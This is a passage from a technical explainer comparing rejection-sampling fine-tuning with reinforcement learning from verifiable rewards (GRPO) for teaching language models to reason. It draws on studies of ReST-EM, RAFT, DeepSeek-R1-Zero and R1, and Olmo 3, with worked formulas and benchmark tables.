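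Repeating the loop raised accuracy in mathematics to 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, while a single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%. In programming, the second round made test results worse, probably because the model was overfitting to a small set of problems. Restarting from the pretrained model each round gave some protection against this. A model trained by continuing from the latest version instead did about as well on the programming problems it was trained for but clearly worse on another coding test.

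### Why repeating the loop can work

The "EM" in ReST-EM stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is a response that would solve the problem. The aim is to raise the total probability of all correct responses, which is the pass rate:

```
log P(correct | x) = log Σ_y p(y | x) · r(x, y)
```

where r is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Nobody can add this up over every possible response, so the method alternates between two easier steps:

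- **Expectation:** hold the weights fixed and find out how the correct responses are distributed. Sampling from the model and discarding the failures does this.
- **Maximization:** hold that collection fixed and adjust the weights to make it as probable as possible. This is supervised fine-tuning.

Suppose a model answers a problem with correct solution A with probability 0.2, correct solution B with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer with probability 0.7. About two thirds of the accepted attempts will be A and one third B. A model that learned to match this mixture exactly would raise its pass rate from 0.3 to 1 in one round, but it would still write A twice as often as B. Removing duplicates from the accepted attempts gives A and B equal weight in training, which helps the model keep using the rarer method.

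If both steps are exact, alternating them never lowers the objective. The drop in programming scores does not contradict this guarantee, because real training uses limited samples and fits them imperfectly, and the guarantee covers only the training problems. The exact method also gives every problem the same total weight, whatever its pass rate. Pooling all the correct attempts instead gives more weight to problems with higher pass rates, as the 74% share in the worked example shows, and a cap partly restores the balance.

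Ordinary reinforcement learning continually samples from the latest weights. ReST-EM keeps the sampling model fixed for a whole round, which makes it easier to run with large models.

### Failures and lucky successes

In the worked example, the model learns nothing from the 114 of 192 attempts that are wrong, though these may contain common mistakes worth discouraging. V-STaR, a successor to STaR, uses wrong solutions to help train a verifier alongside the language model. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), this improved test accuracy by 4% to 17% on mathematics and code. RLVR uses the wrong attempts to change the language model itself.

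Correct answers with bad reasoning cause the opposite problem, because RFT trains the model to reproduce the reasoning along with the answer. If a model reasons soundly in a tenth of its attempts at a five-option question and guesses in the rest, 64% of the accepted attempts are guesses. Zelikman and colleagues found such reasoning in STaR's accepted answers, for instance a bare statement that the chosen option had the property the question asked for.

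Researchers disagree about how best to get more correct answers without getting more that are correct by luck. When Zelikman and colleagues used higher temperatures instead of hints, they got more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. Singh and colleagues found in early trials that hints produced many such answers, so they relied on temperature. The strength of the models may explain part of the difference. Zelikman's team used GPT-J, which could solve few problems by sound reasoning, so luck would have accounted for a larger share of its correct answers than of those from PaLM 2, which Singh's team used.

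### Between two rounds of reinforcement learning

Developers still use rejection sampling, often together with reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model from Tencent that interprets images and plans actions for robots. Tencent first fine-tuned a pretrained model on a broad collection of questions and answers, including a few tens of thousands of examples with written-out reasoning, which people and models had produced together. A first round of reinforcement learning then improved the model's reasoning.

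Tencent used the resulting model to write training data. It made four attempts at each question from a large pool with known answers but no reasoning, and the attempts went through three filters:

- The answer had to score above a threshold on the reward used in reinforcement learning, such as the overlap between a predicted box around an object and the true one.
- A language model checked whether the reasoning was coherent, free of repetition and based on the image.
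- Questions on which the attempts agreed got preference, as a guard against lucky guesses.

Tencent kept about a million examples. It then went back to the pretrained model and fine-tuned it on these, together with the remaining questions that had only answers. In a second round of reinforcement learning, Tencent trained two copies, one on tasks with graded scores and one on right-or-wrong tasks, and merged their weights. DeepSeek had similarly gone back to an earlier model for R1, fine-tuning it on about 800,000 examples.

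Tencent's reasons for the detour were that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to produce reasoning in bulk and had narrowed the range of what the model wrote. Starting fresh kept the reasoning without the narrowing. The finished model averaged 65.6 on 38 benchmarks, against 61.2 for Qwen3.6-A3B, the strongest rival of similar size, but those scores reflect the whole pipeline and don't isolate the contribution of rejection sampling.

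The filters deal with lucky reasoning better than they keep easy problems from dominating. At a pass rate of 0.9, all four attempts are correct 66% of the time, compared with less than 1% at a pass rate of 0.3. Preferring agreement among attempts therefore favours questions that are already easy for the model.

The pipeline needed human-written reasoning only for the small starting set, but each of the million examples needed a reference answer. Some answers in Tencent's training data were instrument measurements, such as distances from depth sensors. For videos of people interacting, annotators had to record by hand where each person was looking or pointing and what emotion they showed.

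## Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and how it compares with rejection sampling

RLVR also trains on the wrong attempts that rejection sampling throws away, and makes them less likely. Studies comparing the two methods disagree about how large the difference between them is and where it comes from, though many researchers assume that training on wrong attempts makes RLVR much stronger.

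### The policy gradient

Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights in the direction that makes a given response y more probable. In mathematical notation this direction is ∇ log p(y | x), the gradient of the response's log-probability given the prompt x. A policy-gradient algorithm takes the same kind of step on the model's own attempts, but first multiplies each step by a number A that measures how good the attempt was:

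```
change in weights ∝ average over sampled attempts y of  A(y) · ∇ log p(y | x)
```

If A, called the advantage, is positive, the attempt becomes more probable, and if it is negative, less probable. The further A is from zero, the larger the step. As Lambert explains, the common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate A and how they keep the steps from getting too large.

The oldest version, REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, can use the reward itself as A. The updates are noisy because a few attempts scored 0 or 1 give only a rough estimate of the model's average performance. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward on that problem. This leaves the expected update unchanged because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so if every attempt gets the same A, the steps cancel out on average.

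### GRPO step by step

PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF when Meta trained Llama 2, gets its baseline from a second network, usually about as large as the language model, that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without this network and so saves a lot of memory and computing. It works as follows:

1. Sample a group of attempts at one problem, often 8 and sometimes 64.
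2. Score each attempt.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage, and every token in the attempt gets the same one.
4. Update the weights, with a limit on how far each token's probability can be pushed.
5. If wanted, subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from.

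Suppose a model makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The two positive advantages and six negative ones add up to zero.

*SPPO* (2026) gives the general formula for a group in which a share p of the attempts is correct:

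```
advantage of a correct attempt = + √( (1 - p) / p )
advantage of a wrong attempt   = - √( p / (1 - p) )
```

The rarer outcome therefore gets the larger advantage in absolute value. If one attempt in eight is correct, it gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If seven are correct, the one failure gets −2.65.

If all eight attempts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. The standard deviation is also zero, and software usually skips the problem, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes. For the three problems in the previous section, with pass rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.02, all eight attempts have the same result 43%, 6% and 85% of the time, respectively.

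Unanimous groups also become more common as the model improves. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, trained a model with GRPO on 100 problems of mixed difficulty. Unanimous groups made up 26–29% of groups in the first 25 steps and 61–70% in the last 25, so by the end most of the sampling was wasted. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, samples extra problems and keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong attempt. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) includes the same condition in its training objective. Another remedy is to set the number of samples for each problem according to its pass rate and the size of its gradients. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* reports that this made rejection sampling learn two to four times as fast, and that GRPO benefited similarly.

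### Limits on the update

Sampling is expensive, so developers often make several updates from one batch of attempts. After the first update, the attempts come from a slightly outdated model. GRPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ, a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. For each token it maximizes

```
min( ρ · A ,  clip(ρ, 1 - ε, 1 + ε) · A )
```

where "clip" holds ρ within the given range. With ε at 0.2, a token that had probability 0.5 and a positive advantage is pushed up only until it reaches 0.6. With a negative advantage, the push stops at 0.4. If an update moves the token the wrong way, the limit doesn't apply, and the next update can correct the error in full.

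On the first update from a batch, ρ is 1, so clipping has no effect when a developer makes only one update per batch, as DeepSeek did in *DeepSeekMath*. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, removed both the ratio and the clipping when training three small models on grade-school word problems. The average scores on five English mathematics benchmarks were 0.1 to 1.0 points higher without them.

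The penalty in the last step is computed for each token. *DeepSeekMath* subtracts β(s − log s − 1), where s is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's, and β is 0.04. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Chaudhry and *Reasoning Curriculum* both left out the penalty, and *Reasoning Curriculum* did so to encourage exploration.

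The original formula also averages over the tokens in each attempt. A wrong attempt of 1,000 tokens is therefore penalised a tenth as much per token as a wrong attempt of 100 tokens, which favours long wrong attempts. DAPO averages over all the tokens in the batch instead.

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO with scores from a neural reward model rather than verifiable rewards. DeepSeek had trained the reward model on judgements of whether answers were correct. With 64 samples for each of about 144,000 questions, GRPO raised a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K's grade-school problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH's competition problems.

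### From the policy gradient to fine-tuning on correct attempts

The two families are closer than their names suggest. Let P be the pass rate on a problem, which is the total probability of all the correct responses. REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline increases P, and its expected update is the gradient of P:

```
∇P = Σ over correct y of  ∇p(y | x)
   = Σ over correct y of  p(y | x) · ∇ log p(y | x)
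   = P · [ average of ∇ log p(y | x) over correct attempts ]
```

The second line follows because the gradient of log p is ∇p / p. The expression in square brackets is the gradient for fine-tuning on correct attempts. On any one problem, the REINFORCE step is therefore, on average, the rejection-sampling step multiplied by the pass rate, so both methods push the model in the same direction.

This holds only while the attempts come from the current model. RLVR adds fresh samples throughout training, a baseline and the use of failures. Averaged over all attempts, ∇ log p is zero, so the average direction for correct attempts determines the average direction for wrong ones. With unlimited samples and small steps, the failures would therefore add no information, but they can help in practice because real groups are small. If two of eight attempts are correct, training on those two raises their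 probability at the expense of every other output, including correct solutions that the model didn't happen to sample. Lowering the probability of the six failures gives some probability back to those solutions.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what each method maximizes when there are many problems. REINFORCE maximizes the average pass rate. Rejection sampling that gives each problem equal weight maximizes the average logarithm of the pass rate, and GRPO maximizes the average of arcsin √P, up to a constant. The practical difference is in how much each method cares about a small gain in the pass rate on different problems:

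| Pass rate | REINFORCE | Rejection sampling, equal weight per problem | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 50 | 7.1 |

These weights assume very large groups. With eight samples per problem, most groups on the hardest problem contain no correct attempt, so that problem's average weight falls to about 7.5 for rejection sampling and 2.6 for GRPO. If a developer pools all the correct attempts without a cap, as in the previous section's first example, the weights in the REINFORCE column apply instead.

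GRPO gives extra weight to problems that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed because it divides by the standard deviation. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) rewrites the GRPO objective as √(p(1 − p)) times the difference between the average scores of correct and wrong attempts. Without the division, the factor would be p(1 − p), as *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows for a related algorithm. Some researchers want to drop the division because of this extra weight. Lambert points out that dropping it would reduce the weight on a hard problem that the model has just solved once, which may be the most useful problem in the batch.

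Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to the plain pass rate. All of them are highest when the model solves every problem every time, so a flexible enough model, fully trained, would perform equally well with any of them. They also note that no version of the policy gradient can make progress on a problem if neither the model nor an engineer can produce a correct answer to it. If their analysis covered everything that matters in practice, the choice between rejection sampling and GRPO would matter little.

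### Evidence that rejection sampling nearly keeps up

*DeepSeekMath* contains an early comparison of GRPO with rejection sampling, using a model with 1.3 billion weights. Rejection sampling from the continually updated model at first performed about as well as rejection sampling from the original model, then clearly better. GRPO performed better than both, but it used graded scores from a reward model while rejection sampling used right-or-wrong judgements, so learning from failed answers may not explain the difference.

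Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, made a fairer comparison. They tuned the settings of every algorithm. They tested RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), a form of rejection sampling that draws new attempts from the current model in every round, and RAFT++, which adds GRPO's probability ratio and clipping but still trains only on correct attempts. Each round used 1,024 problems from a set of about 860,000 with known answers, with four attempts at each problem. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

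| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base | LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ finished within a point of GRPO on both models, and plain RAFT beat REINFORCE on one of them. RAFT++ learned faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell much faster under RAFT++, so the model soon stopped trying different approaches. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability in one update, kept entropy steadier and improved RAFT++ late in training.

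The researchers then changed REINFORCE one piece at a time to find out why GRPO did better. Removing problems on which every attempt was wrong gave the largest improvement. Removing problems on which every attempt was right helped little, and dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. A version of REINFORCE that drops both kinds of problem scored 56.4 and 28.5, level with GRPO.

Dropping the problems on which every attempt fails explains why GRPO beats the version of REINFORCE that Xiong and colleagues tested, and why RAFT can compete with GRPO. They gave wrong attempts a reward of −1, so when every attempt at a problem was wrong, REINFORCE made all of them less likely and had no correct attempt to make more likely. GRPO avoids this because attempts have zero advantage when the whole group gets the same reward, and RAFT avoids it because it never trains on wrong attempts. GRPO's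 small remaining lead over RAFT++ must therefore have another cause, and the loss of entropy is the best candidate.

### Evidence that GRPO is well ahead

Chaudhry started from the idea that GRPO might work well because of the data it selects. GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when the sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, so in effect it trains on problems of medium difficulty. If this selection were its only advantage, rejection sampling should do as well when trained on the same problems.

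The test used Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion weights, trained with low-rank adapters. A program generated the problems. In each one, the model must start from a range of integers, apply a series of filters and transformations, and report one number. In one example, the model must take the integers from 3 to 51, keep those that are even and divisible by 8, square them, reverse their digits and report the median. A program can check every answer exactly.

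The three training sets were 100 easy problems, 100 of mixed difficulty, and a curated set of the 73 mixed problems that the base model had solved one to seven times in eight attempts. Rejection sampling drew 192 attempts per problem from the base model in a single round, then trained on the correct ones for several passes. GRPO drew eight attempts at each of eight problems in each of 300 steps. Both methods therefore drew 19,200 attempts on the 100-problem sets, but rejection sampling drew only 14,016 on the curated set. Chaudhry tried nine configurations of rejection sampling on each set and kept the best, but ran GRPO with a single recipe taken from earlier work. The table gives accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three runs. The base model scored 67.3%.

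| Training problems | Rejection sampling | GRPO | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

GRPO improved results most on hard problems. The base model solved 29% of these, the models trained by rejection sampling solved between 23% and 30%, and the GRPO models solved between 41% and 58%. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model did as well as the GRPO models, so GRPO mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

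Curating the problems did not help rejection sampling, although Chaudhry had predicted before training that it would. Rejection sampling already ignores problems without a correct attempt. With 192 attempts, it had found at least one correct solution to 95 of the 100 mixed problems, so the filter, which relied on only eight attempts, removed about 15 hard problems that the model could have learned from.

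Two controls show that GRPO's gain depended on checking the answers, though Chaudhry ran each only once. Accuracy fell to 47.7% with random rewards and was 63.7% when the model was rewarded only for stating a final answer. The main complication is that the GRPO models wrote longer solutions, more of which hit the 4,352-token limit and scored zero. Even if every truncated rejection-sampling answer is counted as right and every truncated GRPO answer as wrong, GRPO stays ahead by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a separate set of longer problems, 20–55% of GRPO's answers were cut off, too many to draw a conclusion.

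The size of the gap may not carry over to other settings. Chaudhry tested one synthetic task and one model, with three runs per method. Evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by 2.3 points, which is small compared with GRPO's lead but similar to the effect of curation. Rejection sampling did little better than no training, which suggests that this version of the method was weak. It had no cap on correct attempts per problem, and only 595 of its 7,961 training examples from the mixed set came from hard problems. A cap might have narrowed the gap where it was widest.

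### Sampling once or continually

The two studies used the name "rejection sampling" for quite different procedures. Xiong and colleagues drew fresh attempts from the current model in every round and had hundreds of thousands of problems to choose from. In Chaudhry's main comparison, the base model wrote one batch of attempts at no more than 100 problems, and the model trained on that batch repeatedly. As the model changes, those attempts become a poorer guide to what it now gets right. Fine-tuning on the correct ones is then no longer equivalent to the policy gradient, because the equivalence assumes samples from the current model.

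Chaudhry tested part of this explanation by running three rounds of rejection sampling on the curated problems, each with new attempts from the latest model. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, which closes about 30% of the 10.9-point gap. Three rounds also closed about 30% of the gap when the models sampled their answers instead of always picking the most probable token. With sampling, one round scored 51.2%, three rounds scored 58.5% and GRPO scored 76.3%.

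The 30% is a rough estimate of the value of fresh samples. It could be too high, because three rounds also meant more training steps and more examples. But GRPO renewed its samples 300 times, and nobody ran rejection sampling with that many renewals on this task, so the full effect could be larger. The remaining 70% combines everything else that differed, including the failures, the baseline and a higher learning rate.

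The way the studies measured accuracy could also have hidden a difference between RAFT and GRPO. Xiong and colleagues scored sampled answers from a Qwen model that had only been pretrained. In Chaudhry's experiment, rewarding the base model just for stating an answer raised its sampled accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%, more than any version of rejection sampling did. Some of the rise from 23.6% to over 50% in the earlier study may also come from learning to finish an answer properly, which a model could learn through either RAFT or GRPO. That would make the two methods look more similar at improving reasoning than they are.

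The studies suggest that rejection sampling can perform nearly as well as GRPO if it samples continually from the current model and has plenty of problems to train on. A single round on a small set of problems is a poor substitute. Both methods require the same human work.

### What failures contribute

Carrino and colleagues tested the value of failures directly by setting GRPO's negative advantages to zero. They trained three models on 1,800 grade-school problems. The smallest, with half a billion weights, averaged 19.8 on the English benchmarks before training, 25.6 after GRPO and 17.0 when it learned from correct attempts alone. For the other two models, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion weights, leaving out the failures lowered the average by 0.3 and 1.6 points. They concluded that negative feedback is essential, but their results show this only for the smallest model. The result may have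 more to do with how easily very small models break down than with the value of failures in general.

A model can improve by learning only from its failures. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) separated the reward for correct attempts from the penalty for wrong ones. According to Chaudhry, training with the penalty alone often matched GRPO. Training with the reward alone made a single attempt more likely to succeed, but made it less likely that at least one of many attempts would succeed.

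A model can improve without ever being told what is right, and *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) attributes this to what the model already knows from pretraining. Suppose it gives the right answer with probability 0.3 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2. If training halves the probability of the first wrong answer to 0.25, the other two answers share the freed probability in proportion to their original probabilities. The right answer rises to 0.45 and the second wrong answer to 0.30, until training penalizes that one too. The method depends on the right answer starting with a reasonable probability. If it started at 0.001, nearly all the freed probability would go to other wrong answers.

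Other researchers have found the effect less general. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) confirms that training on correct attempts alone quickly reduces entropy and shortens responses, while training on wrong attempts alone preserves entropy and lengthens responses. But it finds that either approach harms reasoning. On a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, training on wrong attempts alone matched DAPO but did not beat it when each problem allowed 32 attempts. The researchers believe the stronger claim holds only for certain models.

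Penalizing a wrong answer can also penalize the good reasoning in it. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a solution with nine sound steps and one mistake is penalized throughout. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) measured how much a single GRPO update on each question raised the probability of the correct responses. The increase was smallest on questions where the wrong responses were partly correct. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) tries to locate the first error instead, which would also let a model learn from groups in which every attempt is wrong.

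Near-misses can still be the most useful failures to train on. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites research in which a model learned much more from near-misses than from random errors, and it trains a separate model to produce wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. This is consistent with the evidence on partly correct answers if learning from the mistake itself helps the model and penalizing the sound steps around it does harm.

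Training on failures also makes sense when a verifier is better at detecting wrong answers than at confirming right ones. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains only on rejected attempts and adjusts the penalty for each problem according to how many attempts the verifier did not reject. On two models, it had the highest average chance of at least one success in 16 attempts among the reinforcement-learning methods tested, and it came first in nine of ten combinations of model and benchmark. GRPO did better in the remaining combination, which used a set of olympiad problems on which the verifier had caught the smallest share of wrong attempts.

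## Whether supervised fine-tuning can be skipped

Rejection sampling and RLVR both need a model that already gets some attempts right. Developers traditionally used supervised fine-tuning to produce one. The second premise of the case against human teaching requires that a model's own checked attempts can replace demonstrations. If they can, supervised fine-tuning should be unnecessary. DeepSeek tested this by skipping the stage entirely.

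### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights. The prompt contained an instruction to reason before answering, but no worked examples. In each of 10,400 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over the whole run.

The best-known result is on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American competition for high-school students. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 problems to 23. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek made from the same base model with conventional supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, scored 39.2%.

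R1-Zero's solutions also became longer and more self-critical. DeepSeek tracked ten words that suggest second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" hardly appeared in the first 4,000 steps and became common only after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens at about that time, which may have contributed to the increase.

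DeepSeek explains that imitation might not teach this habit because people usually leave their checking and false starts out of the solutions they write down. The habit had some basis in the pretraining text, which contained a lot of mathematics and code, but no one had fine-tuned the model on examples of it. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning without a supervised stage also improved accuracy across a diverse range of base models. Its experiments suggest that starting from traditional supervised fine-tuning may limit the development of advanced reasoning.

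Pure reinforcement learning roughly doubled the AIME score of the conventional model, DeepSeek-V3, but R1-Zero was a much worse assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single solution. It was also weak at writing and general questions, which its rewards did not cover. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, it scored 46.6%, against 86.1% for DeepSeek-V3. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judges answers to open-ended requests, R1-Zero scored 24.7% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.0%.

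### How DeepSeek built the released model

DeepSeek brought back supervised fine-tuning for the released R1, in two separate rounds. The table includes the model's intermediate versions, which DeepSeek calls Dev1 to Dev3. ArenaHard is another test of open-ended requests with a model as judge.

| Version | Last training stage | AIME 2024 | IFEval | ArenaHard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
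| Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | Base model fine-tuned on 804,745 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

DeepSeek trained Dev1 on the few thousand examples in what it calls the cold start, a small round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. To make the examples, DeepSeek sampled several solutions from R1-Zero for each of several thousand problems and kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators then rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the rest using their versions as a guide. Finally, people checked the results.

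DeepSeek's motive was mainly commercial. It wanted the model to reason in the first person and in the user's language because users find that more engaging. It warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that it reflects DeepSeek's design choices rather than human-like intelligence.

Dev1's AIME score shows how much a model can learn from a small number of good traces (written-out reasoning that leads to an answer). Fine-tuning on the cold-start examples alone raised the base model's score from 15.6% to 59.0%, about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero needed 5.3 million attempts to achieve. Supervised fine-tuning efficiently passed on what reinforcement learning had found, but it depended on an earlier reinforcement learning run.

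### Counting the human work in R1

R1's reinforcement learning used about 88,000 reasoning problems: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming competitions, 8,000 software bugs from GitHub, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. People had written many of these for exams, contests and bug reports, often with answers. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because it could not reliably check them.

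DeepSeek also used people's solutions to build tests for 7,655 problems from two programming-contest websites, because the original tests were not public. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated candidate tests. DeepSeek then used correct contest submissions to remove invalid tests, and kept those that exposed errors in incorrect submissions. It never used the submissions as demonstrations, but the verifier would have been much worse without them.

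About 600,000 of the 804,745 examples in the second supervised stage came from rejection sampling with Dev2. When simple rules could not check an attempt, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with the reference answer. The other 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and software engineering, and many came from V3's own fine-tuning data. For some of these tasks, V3 also wrote reasoning to go before the answer, and annotators checked the outputs for accuracy.

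For helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. The model DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek discarded pairs with no clear winner. For safety, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. *DeepSeek-R1* does not specify who applied the labels.

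Going by the totals, DeepSeek reduced its use of human data but did not eliminate it. People did not write the 600,000 reasoning solutions, and paying them to write that many would have been prohibitively expensive. But they rewrote and checked the cold-start examples, checked other outputs, and supplied most of the problems and answers. DeepSeek also says it used human annotation to create supervised data where it had no reliable reward. It considers "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier, and sufficient computational resources" most important for reasoning.

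R1, which went through supervised stages, was much better than R1-Zero at programming but worse on a mathematics test and a science test. Its rating on the contest site Codeforces was 2,029, compared with 1,444 for R1-Zero. But R1-Zero scored 88.1% to R1's 78.8% on China's 2024 high-school mathematics olympiad, and 75.8% to 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These differences can't be attributed to supervised fine-tuning alone, because R1-Zero also received about two and a half times as much computing and had a longer limit on its solutions. Still, it is hard to argue from these scores that a model needs demonstrations to become good at mathematics. R1 clearly improved on R1-Zero in readability, programming and handling ordinary requests.

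### Most demonstrations now come from other models

Most developers since R1 have not repeated the R1-Zero experiment at full scale. They can instead train on reasoning generated by existing models, which is far cheaper than paying people to write it and usually easier than discovering it through reinforcement learning.

The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 is a good example because the institute published its data and the scores after every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes about 2.27 million examples for the supervised stage of the smaller reasoning model, which has 7 billion weights. Most of the responses came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. For some programming problems, the institute used rejection sampling with a teacher model, sampling up to 16 solutions from QwQ-32B and keeping those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1.

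*InstructGPT*'s successors therefore differ from it in who writes the examples as well as in how many there are:

| Model or recipe | Examples before reinforcement learning | Who wrote the responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT | 12,725 prompts | Mostly contractors |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | None | No one |
| DeepSeek-R1, cold start | A few thousand | R1-Zero, with rewriting by people and DeepSeek-V3 |
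| Olmo 3 Think, 7 billion weights | 2.27 million | Mostly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 |

Imitating another model can produce a strong model without any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on R1's roughly 800,000 examples and did no further training. In the Allen Institute's tests, one of these models, with 32 billion weights, scored 70.3% on AIME 2024. The Olmo model of the same size scored 73.5% after its supervised stage, and the later stages raised this to 80.6%. They raised its score more on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints on the form of an answer, from 37.0% to 68.1%.

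Imitation also has limits. Ettinger and colleagues further fine-tuned an already fine-tuned development version of the smaller model on answers from Qwen3 32B, which scored well above it. The smaller model's average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. They suspect that Qwen3 32B's answers were worse than the ones the smaller model had already learned from.

The same answers became useful when the researchers paired each one with an answer from a much weaker model and trained Olmo to prefer the larger model's answer. They assumed that answer was better, so no one had to judge the pairs. This training raised the average to 72.9. The method, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. In a related comparison, with one run of each version, reinforcement learning reached an average of 74.1 when it followed DPO and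 71.9 when it directly followed supervised fine-tuning.

Sometimes the supervised stage mainly teaches a format. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes a supervised warm start on 6,000 prompts for models that did not naturally write out their thinking before they answered. The example responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google hides that model's reasoning, so the researchers asked it to make up a plausible thinking trace before each response. Examples from GPT-4.1-mini gave similar results, which suggests that the choice of teacher mattered little. In some runs, the researchers skipped the warm start and prompted two base models to use the format instead.

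All these recipes need far fewer human demonstrations than their size suggests, but they don't all support the second premise, that a model can learn from its *own* checked attempts. R1-Zero did, but Olmo 3 learned largely from the attempts of other models, which is possible only if a suitable model already exists and its owner permits the use. A company with the best model has no stronger teacher, so it has more need of a method like R1-Zero's.

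### Reasoning traces before fine-tuning begins

A developer can also skip the supervised stage in name only, by moving its contents earlier in training. Many developers now add midtraining between pretraining and the later stages, in which the model trains on a smaller, carefully chosen body of text. In a lecture from December 2026, Lambert describes this text as the best of the web plus reasoning traces, and calls it "crucial to scaling RL well". He says midtraining overlaps heavily with supervised fine-tuning, and that it is unclear whether even the laboratories still have a true base model, one with minimal ability to reason step by step.

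The Olmo project's RL-Zero models also illustrate this overlap. Like R1-Zero, they were trained by reinforcement learning directly on the base model. The mathematics version used 13,300 problems, and its AIME scores improved greatly in the first few hundred steps and slowly after that. But the base model had already been trained on instructions and thinking traces during midtraining, which the institute included to prepare it for later stages. So the model had learned from worked reasoning even though the experiment skipped the supervised stage.

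The institute also applied the same reinforcement learning to two early base models with different midtraining text. The one with too little reasoning data never learned to write longer solutions or developed habits such as backtracking and checking its answer. This supports Lambert's view, though it compares only two models, and the sources are not independent because Lambert worked on Olmo 3.

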